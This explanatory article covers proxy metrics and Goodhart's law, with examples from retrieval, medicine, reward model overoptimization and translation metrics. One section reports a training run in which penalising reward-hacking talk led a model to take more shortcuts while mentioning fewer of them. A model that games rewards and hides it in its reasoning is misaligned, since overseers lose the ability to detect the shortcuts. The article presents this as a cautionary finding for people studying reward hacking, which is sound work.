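Suppose a shop tests a new retriever on 1,000 questions, each with one relevant document, so recall is the share of questions for which the retriever finds that document. The reader model can answer most of the 700 common questions without the document, but it depends almost entirely on the document to answer the other 300.

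| | Common questions | Specialised questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Document found, old retriever | 350 (50%) | 150 (50%) | 500 (50%) |
| Document found, new retriever | 420 (60%) | 120 (40%) | 540 (54%) |
| Right answers if found | 90% | 95% | |
| Right answers if not found | 80% | 5% | |
| Right answers, old retriever | 595 | 150 | 745 |
| Right answers, new retriever | 602 | 123 | 725 |

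The new retriever raises overall recall by 4 points, but accuracy falls by 2 because recall drops on the specialised questions and rises only on the common ones. Finding the document helps with both kinds of question, but a point of recall adds 0.9 points of accuracy on the specialised questions and only 0.1 on the common ones.

The average effect of a point of recall is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 points of accuracy, so a team using averages would expect a gain of 4 × 0.34, or about 1.4 points. The correct formula is

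ΔA = average(Δr) × average(b) + cov(Δr, b),

where Δr is the change in recall on a question and b is the accuracy that each point of recall adds there. Here the covariance is −3.4 points, which turns the expected gain into a loss of 2. With the same losses on specialised questions, average recall would have to rise by 24 points just to keep accuracy level. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for medicine: a proxy's average effect on the outcome has to exceed some threshold, and being positive isn't enough.

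A drug can raise a proxy and lower the outcome even when the two are perfectly correlated among patients who take the drug and among those who don't. Suppose a patient's outcome is Y = S − 2Z, where S is the proxy and Z is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the rest. Within each group, S predicts Y exactly, but if the drug raises S by 1, it lowers Y by 1.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

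1. Better proxy scores go with better outcomes.
2. The change shifts the whole distribution of proxy scores upwards, not just the average.
3. At any given proxy score, outcomes are at least as good with the change as without it.

The retriever meets the first two conditions but not the third. When it finds the document, the share of right answers falls from 91.5% to 91.1%. When it doesn't, the share falls from 57.5% to 50.7%, because more of the missed documents now belong to specialised questions. A team can't check the third condition for a new change without measuring the outcome, so it has to rely on past changes of the same kind. Reporting recall separately for common and specialised questions takes less work and would have revealed the problem here.

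### When the proxy becomes the target

The risk grows when a team selects or trains systems to raise the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four kinds of failure:

- *Regressional.* A high score reflects luck and other irrelevant things as well as quality, so choosing the highest score selects for those too. The inflated lead of the best of 20 equal variants is an example.
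- *Extremal.* The relationship holds over the usual range and breaks beyond it. Giving the reader ten documents instead of five may help, while giving it two hundred makes the right one hard to find.
- *Causal.* Something else produced both the proxy and the outcome, so raising the proxy directly does nothing. Short help-desk conversations often mean that the customer got a quick answer. Ending every conversation after two messages would make them shorter without answering anyone.
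- *Adversarial.* Someone with a different goal exploits the measure. If the shop rewards its product teams each time the search returns their pages, a team can fill its pages with words from common questions.

Testing on more questions helps only with the regressional kind, and only with the part that comes from chance.

The gap between a proxy and the outcome can grow as a model is optimized against the proxy. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using reward models, which score a language model's answers. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimized a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at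 first and later fell.

For the method of sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, they fitted the large model's score with

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For this method the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 answers, and sampling more would make the chosen answer worse on average. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage.

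The large reward model was itself a proxy for human judgement, so the curves don't show exactly where people would have noticed a decline. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is only a rough guide to training results, so developers still have to judge the answers by other means during training.

### Translations chosen by the metric that grades them

Machine translation has good data on this because researchers have many automatic metrics to compare. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it *metric interference* when developers tune a system with the same metric they then use to evaluate it, or with a related one.

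In one experiment, a language model wrote 20 Chinese translations of each English text, and a metric was used to choose among them. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks that score translation quality. BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a reference translation. The baseline is a single translation made by taking the most likely token at each step.

| How the program chose the translation | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
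|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single translation | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| Chosen with COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| Chosen with BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

Choosing translations with either neural metric raised that metric's own score and lowered the other three. The lower scores don't show that the translations got worse, because chrF and BLEU penalise good translations that use different words from the reference. In earlier studies, people generally preferred translations chosen this way to single ones. The more likely problem is the size of the gain. Where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points. In ordinary comparisons, a COMET difference that large would mean people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

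Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings rather than with chrF. The distortion was also uneven across texts. COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction for about 63% of them and disagreed on roughly a third.

The usual remedy is to grade translations with a different metric from the one used to choose them, but this fails if the two metrics share faults. COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75, and choosing with BLEURT inflated COMET scores too, though less than choosing with COMET did. In the other three language directions tested, all the neural metrics showed a gain from choosing with a neural metric, which a team could easily mistake for independent confirmation.

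Interference was milder when metrics were used only to select training data. The researchers used each of three metrics to select 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, then trained a small model on each selection. On most metrics, all three models beat one trained on a random sample. But each model got the best score on the metric used to select its data, so the scores couldn't show which metric was the best filter.

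Their correction, MINTADJUST, works as follows:

1. Collect translations from systems that didn't use the affected metric, and score them with many metrics.
2. Train a model to predict the affected metric's score from the other scores.
3. For the tuned system, replace the affected metric's score with this prediction.

If a translation has a high COMET score but the other metrics rate it as ordinary, MINTADJUST's prediction will be ordinary too. On a 2024 test set with human ratings, MINTADJUST ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs, and it did especially well with high-quality systems. It doesn't need human ratings to run. But tuning can inflate the other metrics too, and the method needs enough of them to limit the effect of any one metric's faults.

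### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for *reward hacking*, or using a shortcut to score well instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that works only on the tests. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning are a useful proxy for shortcuts taken, as long as training doesn't discourage the model from mentioning them.

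*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

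If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone counting hacking-related words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. It was a small run that didn't lead to a production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

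### How people come to choose a bad proxy

A team can also pick a proxy for the wrong reason before any optimization starts. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will develop long COVID, but its records contain only diagnosis codes and survey answers, so it has to choose which of these will stand for the condition. A program can measure how accurately a model predicts each candidate, but not how well the candidate represents long COVID, because the records don't show which patients actually developed it.

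*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested how people choose a proxy. Its 48 participants used a tool that quickly built a model for any proxy they proposed. Depending on the version, the tool recommended proxies that fitted the goal, that models predicted well, or that offered the best trade-offs between the two.

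Fast feedback let participants explore more efficiently, but it also drew them towards proxies with high prediction scores, even when those proxies fitted the goal badly. This bias also appeared when participants received no recommendations. Showing them an estimate of how well each proxy fitted the goal reduced the bias.

A proxy that is easier to predict is sometimes worth using even if it matches the real goal less closely. Doctors would like twelve hours' warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a reliable warning three hours ahead may help patients more than an unreliable earlier one. But in one known failure, an algorithm used future medical costs as a proxy for health needs. Costs also depend on patients' incomes, so the predictions were biased, and a high accuracy score on costs could not have revealed the bias.

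### Using proxies with safeguards

Measuring the outcome directly is often too slow. In the HER2-positive breast cancer trials, it took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die of the disease, but about 13 years for 20% to die. Using disease-free survival as a proxy could therefore halve the length of a trial. Darmon and colleagues describe six applications at Meta in which the real outcome was slow, hard to detect or expensive to label. Four had a proxy that passed their checks, sometimes after correction, and these proxies now support about 7,500 experiments a year. In the other two, the checks led the teams to reject every candidate.

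A team can act on a proxy while continuing to measure the outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the absence of cancer at surgery as grounds for accelerated approval of a breast cancer drug, but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. Buyse and colleagues find this position ambiguous, because trials haven't shown that a treatment's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on relapse or survival, but they consider it defensible for patients. A shop could install a search that raises recall, then remove it if graded answers get worse over the following month. Those graded answers need to stay separate from the ones that guide development, or they become another target to optimize.

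A second metric helps more when its mistakes overlap less with the first one's. Suppose two metrics each misjudge 20% of changes. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 4% of changes, so the second is right on four fifths of the changes that the first misjudges. If their mistakes correlate at 0.75, both are wrong on 0.2² + 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of changes, and the second is right on only a fifth of the changes that the first misjudges. Two neural metrics with similar training data are therefore a weak pair. A neural metric and a set of exact checks, such as whether the answer gives the right number of days, would probably be a better pair.

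When a team revalidates a proxy after tuning systems to raise it, the new sample should include outputs from the optimized system. It should include extra outputs with high proxy scores, since inflated scores are likely to be among them. If people judge the highest-scoring outputs no better than those scoring just below them, raising the proxy further is unlikely to improve the outcome.
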